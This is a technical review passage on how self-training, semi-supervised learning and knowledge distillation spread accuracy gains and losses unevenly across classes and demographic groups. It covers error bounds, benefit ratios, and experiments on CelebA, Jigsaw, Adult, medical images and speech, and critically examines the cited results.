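The experiments used neural networks. In one, hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled CelebA faces but not in the unlabelled ones. Self-training raised the accuracy of gender predictions from 81% to 88%, and most of the predictions it corrected had been wrong because of hair colour. In another, the colour of each handwritten digit matched its class with probability 0.95 in the labelled data and was random in the unlabelled data. Self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%.

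### When the shortcut gains weight instead

Raising the colour match in the digit experiment from 0.95 to 0.97 reversed the outcome. The starting classifier was then only 72% accurate on the unlabelled data, and self-training reduced this to 67%.

A poor start is harmful because the loss falls when the score moves away from 0 in either direction. If the useful features give a score of 0, the loss without the shortcut is 1. Using the shortcut to move the score to 1 or −1 lowers the loss to 0.37, so training increases the shortcut's weight and makes the classifier more confident but no more accurate.

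The same problem can occur in a small group even when the average loss is low. Suppose the useful features give 95% of examples a score of 10 and the other 5% a score of 0. The average loss is only 0.05, but a shortcut that shifts scores up or down by 1 reduces it to about 0.02. The confident 95% contribute almost no gradient to counteract this change, so the uncertain 5% determine what the model learns. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a continuous spread of scores between the confident and uncertain examples.

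The independence condition is hardest to meet in ordinary semi-supervised learning, where the unlabelled data usually come from the same source as the labelled data. If the shortcut still points to the correct class in 95% of unlabelled examples, using it at a score of 3 lowers the average loss from 0.050 to 0.024, so minimising the loss favours keeping it. In this simplified calculation, a shortcut of that strength lowers the loss whenever it is right more than about 73% of the time.

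More photographs from the same lakes and forests would thus do little to stop a bird classifier from relying on backgrounds. The unlabelled pool would need many more photographs of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the first classifier would already have to label a good share of them correctly.

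## Unequal gains across groups in semi-supervised learning

The Matthew effect that Chen, Jiang and colleagues found in FixMatch can also appear in other semi-supervised methods, and it can affect demographic groups as well as classes. Zhu and colleagues were the first to study it systematically. They derived it from an error bound, measured it with their benefit ratio, and tested three semi-supervised methods on image classes, text topics and demographic groups.

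### A three-part error bound

The derivation reduces semi-supervised learning to two rounds. A first model trains on N_L labelled examples until it converges and then labels N_U unlabelled ones. A second model, f, trains on all N = N_L + N_U examples. Its error splits into

$$R_{\text{true}}(f)=\big[R_{\text{true}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)\big]+R_{\text{train}}(f)$$

where R_true is the probability that f disagrees with the true label of a new example, and R_train the probability that it disagrees with the label the example would have had in training.

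The two error rates can differ only on examples whose training label is wrong, so the bracket can't exceed the share of wrong labels. If the first model has an error rate of η′ and the original labels are all correct, that share is η′N_U/N.

R_train has two sources. One is the softness of the labels. Zhu and colleagues treat a soft label as a random draw, so a label of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog is "dog" 30% of the time, and even the best guess is wrong that often. Hard labels remove this error. The other source is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. Together, with probability at least 1 − δ,

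$$R_{\text{true}}(f)\le \underbrace{\eta'\,\frac{N_U}{N}}_{\text{baseline error}}+\underbrace{P(\tilde Y\neq \tilde Y^*)}_{\text{label softness}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{sample size}}$$

where Ỹ is the training label and Ỹ* its most likely value.

A model trained on the labelled examples alone has a similar bound, without the baseline term and with N_L in place of N. Unlabelled data therefore reduce the sampling error but add wrong labels. For two groups that each have 10,000 examples, 400 of them labelled, and baseline errors of 10% and 40%, the bounds with hard labels and δ = 0.05 are 12.6% and 41.4%. Both groups get the same reduction in sampling error, and almost all of the difference in baseline error remains.

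Sample size can also become a major source of disparity. N is the number of independent examples, so if the alterations to each image are too slight, the effective N is much smaller than the nominal count.

### The benefit ratio

The benefit ratio compares three models for each group: one trained on the labelled data alone, one trained with semi-supervised learning, and one trained with true labels for everything. If a is a group's accuracy,

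$$\text{BR}=\frac{a_{\text{semi}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 60% | 40% |
| Semi-supervised | 84% | 36% |
| True labels for all data | 90% | 80% |
| Benefit ratio | 24/30 = 0.8 | −4/40 = −0.1 |

If the groups are equally large, average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 48. True labels for all the data would have cut the gap to 10 points.

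Zhu and colleagues consider a method fair if every group has the same benefit ratio, even if the groups' accuracies differ. If group B also had a ratio of 0.8, its accuracy would be 72%, still 12 points below group A's. In general, when two groups share a ratio r, the accuracy gap between them is (1 − r) times the baseline gap plus r times the gap under full labelling. If full labelling would widen the gap, a method that is fair by this standard can widen it too.

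The ratio also depends on the highest achievable accuracy, which practitioners usually can't measure because they don't have true labels for all their data. Researchers can compute it on benchmarks by hiding labels they already have. When those labels aren't available, Zhu's team suggests estimating it from other knowledge. Even on benchmarks, the ratio is unstable when a group has little to gain. For a group at 88% that could reach 90%, a one-point gain gives a ratio of 0.5 and a one-point loss gives −0.5.

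### Classes with equal numbers but unequal gains

The experiments used MixMatch, UDA and MixText. MixMatch averages the model's predictions for several altered copies of an example and sharpens the result into a pseudo-label. UDA is a form of consistency training. MixText applies a form of mixup to the model's internal representations of text.

The groups were the classes on CIFAR-10, Yahoo! Answers (questions sorted into ten topics) and AG News (four news topics). On CIFAR-100, the models learned 20 broad classes, and Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on the 100 finer classes within them. Jigsaw is a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, grouped by the race or gender of the people a comment mentions, not of the person who wrote it.

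In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled sets each had the same number of examples from every group, but groups with higher baseline accuracy still tended to have higher benefit ratios. Some classes with low baselines had ratios close to zero, and a few of the finer CIFAR-100 classes had negative ones. Class imbalance therefore can't be the only cause of unequal gains. Random error in the baseline accuracies can't easily explain the trend either, because overestimating a group's baseline normally lowers its ratio.

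Losses were more common when labels were few and unevenly distributed. With 150 labels on CIFAR-10, 20 for each of five classes and 10 for each of the rest, MixMatch reduced accuracy on two classes and UDA on four. But some classes with baseline accuracies below 30% improved. Zhu's team thinks this may be because real methods relabel the data in every epoch and so have chances to correct early mistakes, which the two-round analysis doesn't account for.

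### Balancing the Jigsaw data

Zhu and colleagues then tried two remedies on Jigsaw: sampling small groups more often during training, and adding labels. The table gives benefit ratios in per cent for groups defined by toxicity and by the race mentioned:

| | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Labelled data balanced, 400 labels | All data balanced, 400 labels | All data balanced, 800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
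| Toxic, Asian | 24.71 | 28.18 | 28.57 | 13.04 |
| Toxic, Black | 21.76 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 25.00 |
| Toxic, Latin | 28.21 | 25.23 | 11.11 | 7.69 |
| Toxic, white | −9.57 | 33.93 | 40.63 | 24.00 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 27.27 | 14.33 | 15.38 | 3.85 |
| Non-toxic, Black | −8.33 | −11.29 | 14.29 | 10.71 |
| Non-toxic, Latin | −13.82 | −10.37 | 6.90 | 16.67 |
| Non-toxic, white | 29.47 | 3.70 | −7.41 | 20.00 |
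| Standard deviation | 19.28 | 17.29 | 15.29 | 7.64 |

The spread narrows at each step, and the number of groups harmed falls from three to two, then one, then none. The average ratio rises only from about 12% to 15%, so the main effect is to distribute the benefit more evenly.

Most of that improvement would be hard to obtain in practice. Balancing the unlabelled comments requires knowing which are toxic, and Zhu's team calls this "not practical". Balancing only the labelled comments reduces the standard deviation by just two points. Extra labels seem to help more, though the paper is inconsistent about how many labels were used. The last column has a mean of 15.12 and a standard deviation of 7.64, the same figures the appendix gives for 1,200 labels. For 800 labels, the appendix gives a standard deviation of 11.69.

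The individual entries are harder to interpret than the trend. Toxic comments mentioning white people were the largest group in the unbalanced data, with 3,254 comments, yet they were among the three groups that lost accuracy. After balancing, they had the highest ratio, and non-toxic comments mentioning white people had the only negative one. This reversal would occur if the model became more likely to label any comment mentioning white people as toxic, because it would catch more of the toxic comments and wrongly flag more of the non-toxic ones. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect this trade-off between classes rather than how well the model handles each race.

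The result could also be due to chance. The balanced data had about 142 test comments per group, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of almost 4 points. For a group with 27 points to gain, the ratio of −7.41% would mean a loss of only 2 points. Zhu's team ran the CIFAR-100 experiment five times but reported no repeat runs for Jigsaw. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, cites earlier findings that group fairness measures vary sharply between training runs, mostly because of the order of the data.

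The results for gender on Jigsaw also suggest that the benefit ratio is unstable. Before balancing, accuracy varied about half as much between the gender groups as between the race groups (standard deviations of 12.9 and 25.6 points), but benefit ratios varied more than four times as much (88.5 and 19.3).

### How much the bound can predict

From the two bounds, Zhu and colleagues derive a predicted benefit ratio:

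$$\widehat{\text{BR}}=1-\frac{\eta}{\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N_L}}-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here η = η′N_U/N is the share of wrong labels in the training data, and Δ is the reduction in sampling error. The formula assumes that the true labels and the pseudo-labels are equally sharp. With 400 labels among 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.148 − 0.030 = 0.118, so the formula predicts a benefit only if the baseline error is below about 12%.

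That threshold is hard to test. The formula uses each group's effective number of examples, which can exceed the group's size if learning about one group helps with another. If the 10,000 examples were split equally among eight groups and learning about one group didn't help with any other, each group would have 50 labels among 1,250 examples, and the threshold would be about 35%. The threshold for real groups is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

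A more serious problem is that the formula compares upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves. Suppose the baseline model's error is 5%. With 400 labels, its bound is 14.8% and the semi-supervised model's is 7.8%, so the formula predicts a benefit ratio of about 0.6. But 7.8% is still higher than the baseline model's actual error, so the calculation doesn't show that accuracy improved. Zhu's team defends the comparison by arguing that the two bounds are similarly tight, which this example contradicts.

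The sampling term is also too small for a flexible model. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a classifier chosen without looking at the data. A network that memorised 400 labelled comments and guessed on all others would have no training error and a test error near 50%, well above the supposed limit of 14.8%. According to the paper, its analysis can be extended using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of models fits random labels, but the formula above has no such term.

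Finally, the analysis assumes that the second model learns wrong labels as readily as correct ones. It doesn't account for correction by neighbouring examples, which is why the theorem from Cai and colleagues could give much lower bounds for the same baseline errors of 10% and 40%. The bound from this analysis can explain why gains may be unequal when nothing corrects the pseudo-labels, but the evidence that gains are unequal in practice comes from the experiments.

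### Evidence that unlabelled data reduce discrimination

Two years earlier, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Semi-Supervised Learning*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled data and use it to pseudo-label the rest.
2. Divide all the examples into four groups by protected attribute and label (for instance, women with high incomes), and draw the same number from each. Repeat this to make 200 balanced training sets.
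3. Train one model on each set and let the 200 models vote.

The method was tested on health, banking and income records, with half of each dataset labelled. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, a logistic regression without any fairness intervention had a demographic parity difference of 0.215 between men and women. The method reduced this difference to 0.019.

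Nearly all of that reduction comes from the resampling. A comparison method that rebalanced the labelled data alone, with no pseudo-labels, reached 0.022. The voting may account for part of the remaining 0.003. The unlabelled data more clearly improved accuracy, which rose from about 0.728 to 0.745 as the share of unlabelled records used increased from 10% to 100%. Over the same range, the parity difference for logistic regression rose at first and then fell, while for a support vector machine it stayed steady or rose slightly.

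Demographic parity is also a poor indicator of accuracy here. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of men and 11% of women in Adult are high earners. A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity difference of 0.20, and a model can reach 0.019 only by making mistakes. Accuracy for women might have risen or fallen.

So the two studies hardly conflict. Zhang and colleagues divide discrimination into parts due to the model's own limits, to variance (how much predictions depend on the particular training sample) and to noise in the labels. They conclude that unlabelled data do not change the first part, reduce the second and increase the third, so total discrimination falls only if variance falls by more than noise rises. This is essentially the trade-off between sampling error and wrong labels in the later bound. The experiments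 gave different results because one team had labels for half its data and rebalanced the groups, while the other had far fewer labels and mostly used standard methods. *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks (2019)* also reports higher fairness and accuracy with pseudo-labels than with labelled data alone, but again from a classifier built for fairness.

### When biased labels are worse than none

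Adding pseudo-labelled examples of a disadvantaged group improves the group's representation, but the added labels may be wrong in a consistent direction. Ceccon and colleagues compared these two effects, using deliberately corrupted labels instead of pseudo-labels. In seven datasets, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, or removed some or all of the group from training. They measured the gap in true positive rates on an uncorrupted test set.

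Flipping a fifth of one group's positive labels widened the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21 on the Adult dataset, and from 0.01 to 0.09 on a set of chest X-rays. Removing four fifths of that group's examples barely changed the gap in most datasets. Flipped labels did the most damage where other features predicted a person's group, because the model could then learn a separate, wrong rule for that group. In two datasets where those features predicted group only weakly, even flipping every positive label made no statistically significant difference.

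The researchers also compared omitting the group entirely with including it when a fifth of its positive labels were wrong. Omission gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. They conclude that leaving the group out may be preferable, but the evidence is weak. The difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of the six (0.13 ± 0.06, for married and unmarried people on Adult), and in that case omission also narrowed the gap when the labels were correct.

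A classifier that misses many of one group's positive cases mislabels them in the same way. In the loan example, the model missed 40% of group B's repayers, twice the share that Ceccon's team flipped. Unlike random flips, errors in pseudo-labels depend on the features, which could make them easier for the next model to learn. A threshold that rejects many of a group's examples may therefore do less harm than one that accepts them with wrong labels.

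### Medical images and clinical notes

There are few direct replications on demographic groups. Recent work in medicine and speech tests parts of the argument, but usually with a different baseline or a method other than self-training.

The closest medical test is by Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. They used breast MRI scans in which both experts and an existing model had outlined the tumours, and trained one network on each set of outlines, with 349 patients per age group. The Dice score measures how far a network's outline overlaps with the experts', from 0 to 1:

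| Age group | Trained on expert outlines | Trained on machine outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Young (up to 40) | 0.730 | 0.680 |
| Middle (40 to 55) | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| Older (55 and over) | 0.770 | 0.746 |
| Largest gap | 0.040 | 0.066 |

Performance fell for every group with machine labels, but it fell about twice as much for the youngest patients as for the oldest, and the gap grew by 66%. The machine outlines were also less accurate for younger patients. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), the team's separate audit of the same dataset, found that this bias persisted after controlling for where the scans came from.

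The 66% figure is less certain than it looks. When Parikh and colleagues replaced only the older patients' best outlines with machine versions in another experiment, the gap rose from 0.040 to 0.057, which they describe as no meaningful effect. They used a single fixed random seed for all the experiments. They also compared machine labels with expert labels for the same scans, so the results don't show whether adding machine-labelled scans to a small expert set would help or harm younger patients.

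The same study shows that errors in the reference labels can distort an audit. When the team scored the expert-trained network against the machine outlines, the age gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040, an exaggeration of 40%. In other data, such errors could as easily hide a disparity.

Moradi, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically Informed Semi-Supervised Learning Improves Disease Annotation and Equity*, found gaps narrowing instead. They classified types of glaucoma from eye doctors' notes, with 2,954 labelled notes and about 350,000 unlabelled ones. Their models were generative adversarial networks, in which one network invents artificial examples and another learns both to detect them and to classify the real ones. Using a quarter of the labels, they compared these with BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the labelled notes alone:

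| Accuracy by age | BERT, labelled notes only | Standard semi-supervised network | Version given race, gender and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 55 | 78.9% | 78.4% | 83.6% |
| 55 to 70 | 74.9% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| 70 and over | 79.0% | 79.2% | 84.3% |

The age group with the lowest baseline gained the most, even with the standard network, which had no demographic information. Both semi-supervised networks also had smaller disparities in predictive values (the shares of positive and negative predictions that are correct) than BERT in five of six comparisons across race, gender and age. These results are evidence against a general rule that groups with higher baselines gain more, but they are weak evidence about self-training, because this kind of network doesn't train on its own predictions as labels. The test set also had only 105 patients, so one patient in an age group of average size accounts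 for about 3 percentage points.

### Speech and accents

Unlabelled data helped a disadvantaged group more clearly in speech recognition. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to detect African American English. They used its output and coarse geographic information to select recordings from a large store of untranscribed voice queries for semi-supervised training. The gap in word error rate between African American English and mainstream American English fell by 38.5%, with no loss for mainstream speakers. As with the resampling on Adult, the gain followed a deliberate choice of which group's data to add.

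More recent speech studies mostly show what can go wrong without such a choice. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found that a student fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a teacher's transcripts reproduced almost 100% of the teacher's errors word for word. When they used the transcripts only to score the student's own attempts, it repeated 27%. These figures are for all speakers combined, but if a teacher makes more mistakes on one accent, a student that copies nearly all of them would have the same gap.

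Selecting transcripts can add its own bias. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) warns that filters based on how natural a transcript reads can favour fluent sentences that don't match what an accented speaker said. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026) describes a different problem in accent identification. A teacher trained on six accents, which did not include British or Singaporean, had to assign speakers with those accents to one of the six. A teacher trained on eight accents could label both, but its selected pseudo-labels were concentrated in those two categories. The student did not outperform its teacher in either case.

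*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that pseudo-labels for speakers' gender reduced a gap in true positive rates by 28.78%. A separate model supplied these labels so that training could weight the groups differently. Because the pseudo-labels did not give the speakers' emotions, the result is not a replication, though it is easy to mistake for one.

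There are few direct tests, partly because data on speakers is missing. According to *Pseudo2Real* (2025), most public speech collections lack consistent or reliable accent labels, which makes controlled comparisons between accents difficult. *Pseudo2Real* corrects a student model using the difference between real and predicted transcripts in another domain, and acknowledges that this correction may be weak or harmful when the teacher's errors are specific to one accent.

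## Students trained on a teacher's predictions

Knowledge distillation isolates the effect of a teacher's predictions better than self-training does, because researchers usually have a label for every training example. They can train the same student with and without the teacher and compare the results for each group. Self-training has less protection against a bad teacher, since the teacher's predictions are the only labels for its unlabelled examples.

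### The distillation loss

The student minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for the given labels and one for the teacher's predictions:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\ell(y_n,f(x_n))+\alpha\sum_{k}p^{t}_k(x_n)\,\ell(k,f(x_n))\Big]$$

Here y_n is the given label, ℓ the cross-entropy, f the student and p^t_k the teacher's probability for class k. The mixing weight α sets how much the teacher's predictions count in training, from 0 (given labels only) to 1 (teacher's predictions only).

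With cross-entropy, the sum is equivalent to training on a single soft label that blends the two. If the teacher calls the dog photograph a cat with probability 0.6, the blended target for "cat" is 0.3 at α = 0.5, which still favours the true label. At α = 0.9 the target is 0.54, and the student learns the mistake. If the teacher is 95% sure of "cat", the student learns the mistake at any α above about 0.53.

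Before blending, the teacher's logits are usually divided by a temperature T, so that p^t_k is proportional to exp(z_k/T). Sharpening uses the same operation with T below 1, whereas distillation usually sets T above 1 to flatten the probabilities. For a teacher with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for cat:

| Temperature | Dog | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
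| 40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

At a temperature of T = 4, the student also learns that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat, which a hard label can't convey. At T = 40, the target carries almost no information.

### Why a student can beat an identical teacher

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher and often the same training data, yet it is frequently more accurate. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explained this for squared loss in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, showing that each round simplifies the model further. A few rounds therefore prevent overfitting, but more rounds cause underfitting, as Jeong and Chung (2024) summarise in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*.

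In linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, a student trained only on its teacher's predictions, with the same penalty, has its weights shrunk twice. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, split the inputs into independent directions of variation, each with a strength σ². The penalty shrinks the teacher's weight in a direction to 1/(1 + c) of its unpenalised value, where c = λ/σ², and the student's to 1/(1 + c)². For a strong direction with c = 0.1, the weight falls to 91% in the teacher and 83% in the student. For a weak one with c = 1, it falls to 50% and then 25%. A feature that matters only to a small group may vary little across the whole dataset, in which case its weight would be among those that shrink most.

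The shrinking also reduces the student's variance due to label noise, which in the weak direction is a quarter of the teacher's, but the student's systematic error there rises from 50% to 75% of the true weight. This trade-off improves as the labels get noisier, so the best mixing weight grows with the noise. It can exceed 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight and pushes the student away from them. Das and Sanghavi found that values above 1 worked best on several image datasets in which 30% or 50% of the training labels were wrong.

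One proof concerns classification with two equally common classes and a share of labels flipped at random. When few labels are flipped, teacher and student both predict every true label. When nearly half are flipped, both repeat every wrong label. In between, the teacher repeats every wrong label but the student corrects them all, though it becomes less confident on the correctly labelled examples. At one setting of the penalty, the proof covers noise rates from 37.5% to 46.1%.

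The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal similarity between all examples of a class, and no similarity between classes. It also assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly, which is not true when the teacher is less accurate on one group.

### Two clusters, one repaired and one lost

Jeong and Chung derived a formula that shows what happens when errors are concentrated. Counting the teacher as the first model, the t-th model's output for training example i is

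$$y_i^{(t)}=p^t\,\hat y_i+(q^t-p^t)\,\bar y_i+\frac{1-q^t}{K}\mathbf{1}$$

where ŷ_i is the example's given label, ȳ_i the average given label of the examples similar to it, and the last term an even guess over K classes. The numbers p and q lie between 0 and 1, with p smaller than q, and depend on the penalty and on how alike the examples are. Since p^t shrinks faster than q^t, an example's own label loses influence to the average of its cluster. The derivation replaces the softmax function with a straight-line approximation, which is accurate when logits are small.

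In the paper each class forms one cluster. But the averaging depends only on which examples resemble each other, so it applies equally to two groups within a class. Take two equally large clusters of dog photographs, A and B, with no resemblance between them. In A, 60% of the labels are "dog" and 40% "cat". In B the shares are reversed. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, the formula gives these probabilities of "dog":

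| Photograph | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A, labelled "dog" | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Cluster A, labelled "cat" | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Cluster B, labelled "dog" | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Cluster B, labelled "cat" | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The teacher reproduces every label it was given, so it is 60% accurate on A and 40% accurate on B. The student is right about every photograph in A and wrong about every one in B. Average accuracy stays at 50%, while the gap between the clusters grows from 20 points to 100. Further rounds pull all the probabilities towards 0.5 without changing any predictions.

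A cluster is fully repaired once the share of correct labels exceeds the share of each wrong label by more than 1/((q/p)^t − 1). This required lead is 0.5 for the teacher in the example and 0.125 for the student. Like the expansion theorem from Cai and colleagues, this condition depends on the lead over the most common wrong label, not the total error. A cluster with 40% correct labels can therefore recover if the other 60% are split evenly among three wrong classes, because "dog" then leads each of them by 20 points. Consistent mistakes, such as always confusing one breed with cats, cause the damage.

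In Jeong and Chung's experiments, the errors were spread over many classes, and self-distillation helped. With 85% of CIFAR-100's training labels replaced at random, accuracy rose from 35.3% for the teacher to 38.4% for the third student. A single student reached 42.2% when its target split the weight equally between the teacher's two most probable classes. That method relies on the true class often coming second when the teacher is wrong. It would be useless with only two classes, since every example would get the same target.

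### Average gains and losses in the hardest classes

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, measured how real students' gains were distributed. They compared self-distilled image networks with the same networks trained on the given labels alone. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Hardest classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 34-layer network | +0.42 | −2.60 (worst ten) |
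| CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.90 (worst one) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst one) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst one) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | +2.17 | −1.46 (reported as worst one) |

The ImageNet loss is small in absolute terms, since 2.60 points on ten classes with 50 test images each is 13 images out of 500. The worst ten classes are also chosen separately for each model, so they may differ. But accuracy on the worst ten fell by 0.43 to 3.80 points for all six combinations of teacher and student that the team tried, so chance is a poor explanation.

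The long-tailed CIFAR-100 figure seems to be mislabelled, because elsewhere in the paper accuracy on the worst class is zero with or without distillation, while accuracy on the ten worst classes falls from 2.33% to 0.87%, a drop of exactly 1.46 points. When the team repeated distillation, using each student as the next teacher, accuracy on the ten worst classes reached zero in the second round, while average accuracy stayed near 45%.

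Rarity alone doesn't predict the harm, since the worst class in long-tailed CIFAR-10 gained more than the average. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that some classes can be learned from few examples. In the cluster formula, predictions for such a class would start out mostly correct, and averaging would reinforce them.

They also found uneven effects across demographic groups. On the Adult census data, they trained a single decision tree on the predictions of a forest of 500 trees. The student's accuracy, averaged equally over the two income classes, rose by 3.10 points, from 76.2% to 79.3%. The paper's summary reports losses of 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 for Black women.

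These losses apply to narrower groups than those names suggest. The first loss is for Asian-Pacific men with low incomes, while those with high incomes gained 19.6 points. If 31% of Asian-Pacific men had high incomes, as among all men in Adult, accuracy for the whole group rose by about 2 points. Much of the pattern looks like a shift towards predicting high incomes, since accuracy rose by 7.4 points on high earners overall and fell by 1.2 points on the rest.

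The loss for Black women is different because it occurred among those with high incomes, whom such a shift should have helped. White women with high incomes gained 2.7 points. However, 2.38% is one in 42, so the loss may reflect only one or two people. The Adult results show that distillation moves errors between groups, but they are too limited to establish which groups generally lose.

### Confident mistakes and per-class remedies

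To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. For each set, they measured the teacher's average margin on test images, meaning the probability it gave the true class minus the highest probability it gave any other class. The average margin was negative for five of the ten sets, so the teacher was often confidently wrong on those classes. The student was generally even less accurate on them than the teacher.

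They argue that a student trained to match its teacher on training images will also resemble it on new ones, including where the teacher fails. This explains why the student inherits errors, but not why it amplifies them. The teacher in this experiment is a network of the same size as the student, trained on the given labels, so a perfect copy of it would do about as well as the baseline. The extra regularisation and label averaging described above may make the student worse than a copy, since both weaken patterns that few examples support.

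The first remedy gives each class its own mixing weight:

$$\alpha_y=\max\Big(0,\;E\Big[p^t_y-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{k\neq y}p^t_k\Big]\Big)$$

The weight for class y is the teacher's average probability for y when y is correct, minus its average for the other L − 1 classes. With 100 classes, a class gets a weight of 0.90 if the teacher gives it an average probability of 0.9 when it is correct, and 0.19 if that average is 0.2. The student therefore learns the second class mainly from its given labels. Estimating the weights requires labelled images that the teacher hasn't trained on.

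The second remedy changes the penalty for confusing two classes by multiplying the term for mistaking class y for class k by α_k/α_y. For the two classes above, this in effect adds about 1.5 to the easy class's logit whenever the true class is the hard one, so the student has to separate them by a wider margin. Logit adjustment for rare classes works the same way but uses class frequency instead of the teacher's reliability.

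The table gives average accuracy followed by accuracy on the worst ten classes:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 50-layer network | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given labels only | 73.3% / 52.1% | 76.4% / 23.6% | 43.2% / 2.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 75.2% / 54.7% | 76.4% / 22.0% | 45.4% / 0.9% |
| Per-class weights | 75.4% / 56.4% | 76.6% / 23.2% | 48.6% / 4.2% |
| Per-class margins | 75.2% / 56.6% | 76.4% / 23.2% | training failed |

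Both methods recovered most of the ImageNet loss. Shuffling the weights among CIFAR-100's classes lowered accuracy on the worst ten by about 3.5 points, so it matters which classes rely less on the teacher. In long-tailed datasets, some weights are estimated from only a couple of held-out images, which is probably why training with margins failed there. On long-tailed ImageNet, the per-class weights didn't help the worst 100 classes.

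Neither method can be applied directly to self-training, because both need an example's true class to look up its weight, and an unlabelled example has only the label the teacher predicted.

### Higher temperatures and narrower demographic gaps

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou reached a more favourable conclusion about distillation. They trained an 18-layer student on ImageNet with a 50-layer teacher. As the distillation temperature rose from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which this student differed significantly from one trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 408, while the number on which it differed from the teacher fell from 314 to 86. They tested each of the 1,000 classes at the 5% level, so about 50 would differ by chance, which could explain most of the 77 but little of the 408.

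Higher temperatures thus moved the student away from its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses and towards the teacher's. Whether that is good for a group depends on the teacher. In the demographic experiments, the teacher was larger than the student and had smaller gaps. These are the equalized odds differences, in percentage points, for detecting smiles in CelebA and toxic posts in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts:

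| | CelebA, by age | HateXplain, by mention of gender | HateXplain, by mention of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Student without a teacher | 6.11 | 4.79 | 6.41 |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 6.02 | 4.35 | 6.18 |
| Distilled, T = 9 | 5.14 | 1.28 | 2.99 |

Distillation at a temperature of 1 hardly changed the gaps between groups, and raising the temperature narrowed them. In the gender comparison, the student's gap fell below the teacher's, which simple copying can't explain. At temperatures of 20 to 40, the gaps stopped narrowing and accuracy fell, because the teacher's probabilities were almost uniform.

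These results are compatible with the losses that Lukasik and colleagues found. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

- **The teacher.** Most of the losses in *Teacher's pet* come from self-distillation, where the teacher has no advantage in size. In the demographic experiments, the teacher was larger and fairer than the student would have been alone.
- **The groups.** One study looked at the ten hardest classes out of 100 or 1,000, some with very few training examples. The other compared broad groups. Even the smaller CelebA age group made up 22% of the training data.
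- **The measure.** An affected class in the second study may have improved or declined relative to the average. If overall accuracy rises by two points, a class that stays at 40% has fallen behind without losing anything. Equalized odds differences, for their part, can shrink because the better-served group gets worse.
- **The settings.** On ImageNet, *Teacher's pet* used a temperature of 0.9 and a mixing weight of 0.2. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used a weight of 0.8 and temperatures up to 10 in their main experiments.

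Nobody has varied these conditions together in one experiment, for instance by distilling an unfair teacher at high temperatures. If a higher temperature mainly makes the student resemble its teacher, it should make an unfair teacher's student less fair.

### Biases a student picks up from its teacher

An earlier experiment comes close to this test, though at a single temperature. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify gender from faces of seven racial groups. They chose the student's training images so that it would do about equally well on every group. The teacher had the same architecture, but training on a different mix of faces made it more accurate on average and relatively poor on one group.

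After distillation on the balanced images, the student's overall accuracy rose, and the team reports no absolute loss for that group. But the group gained less than the others, which is a smaller share of the gain by the benefit ratio's logic, and a student that had been roughly fair became unfair.

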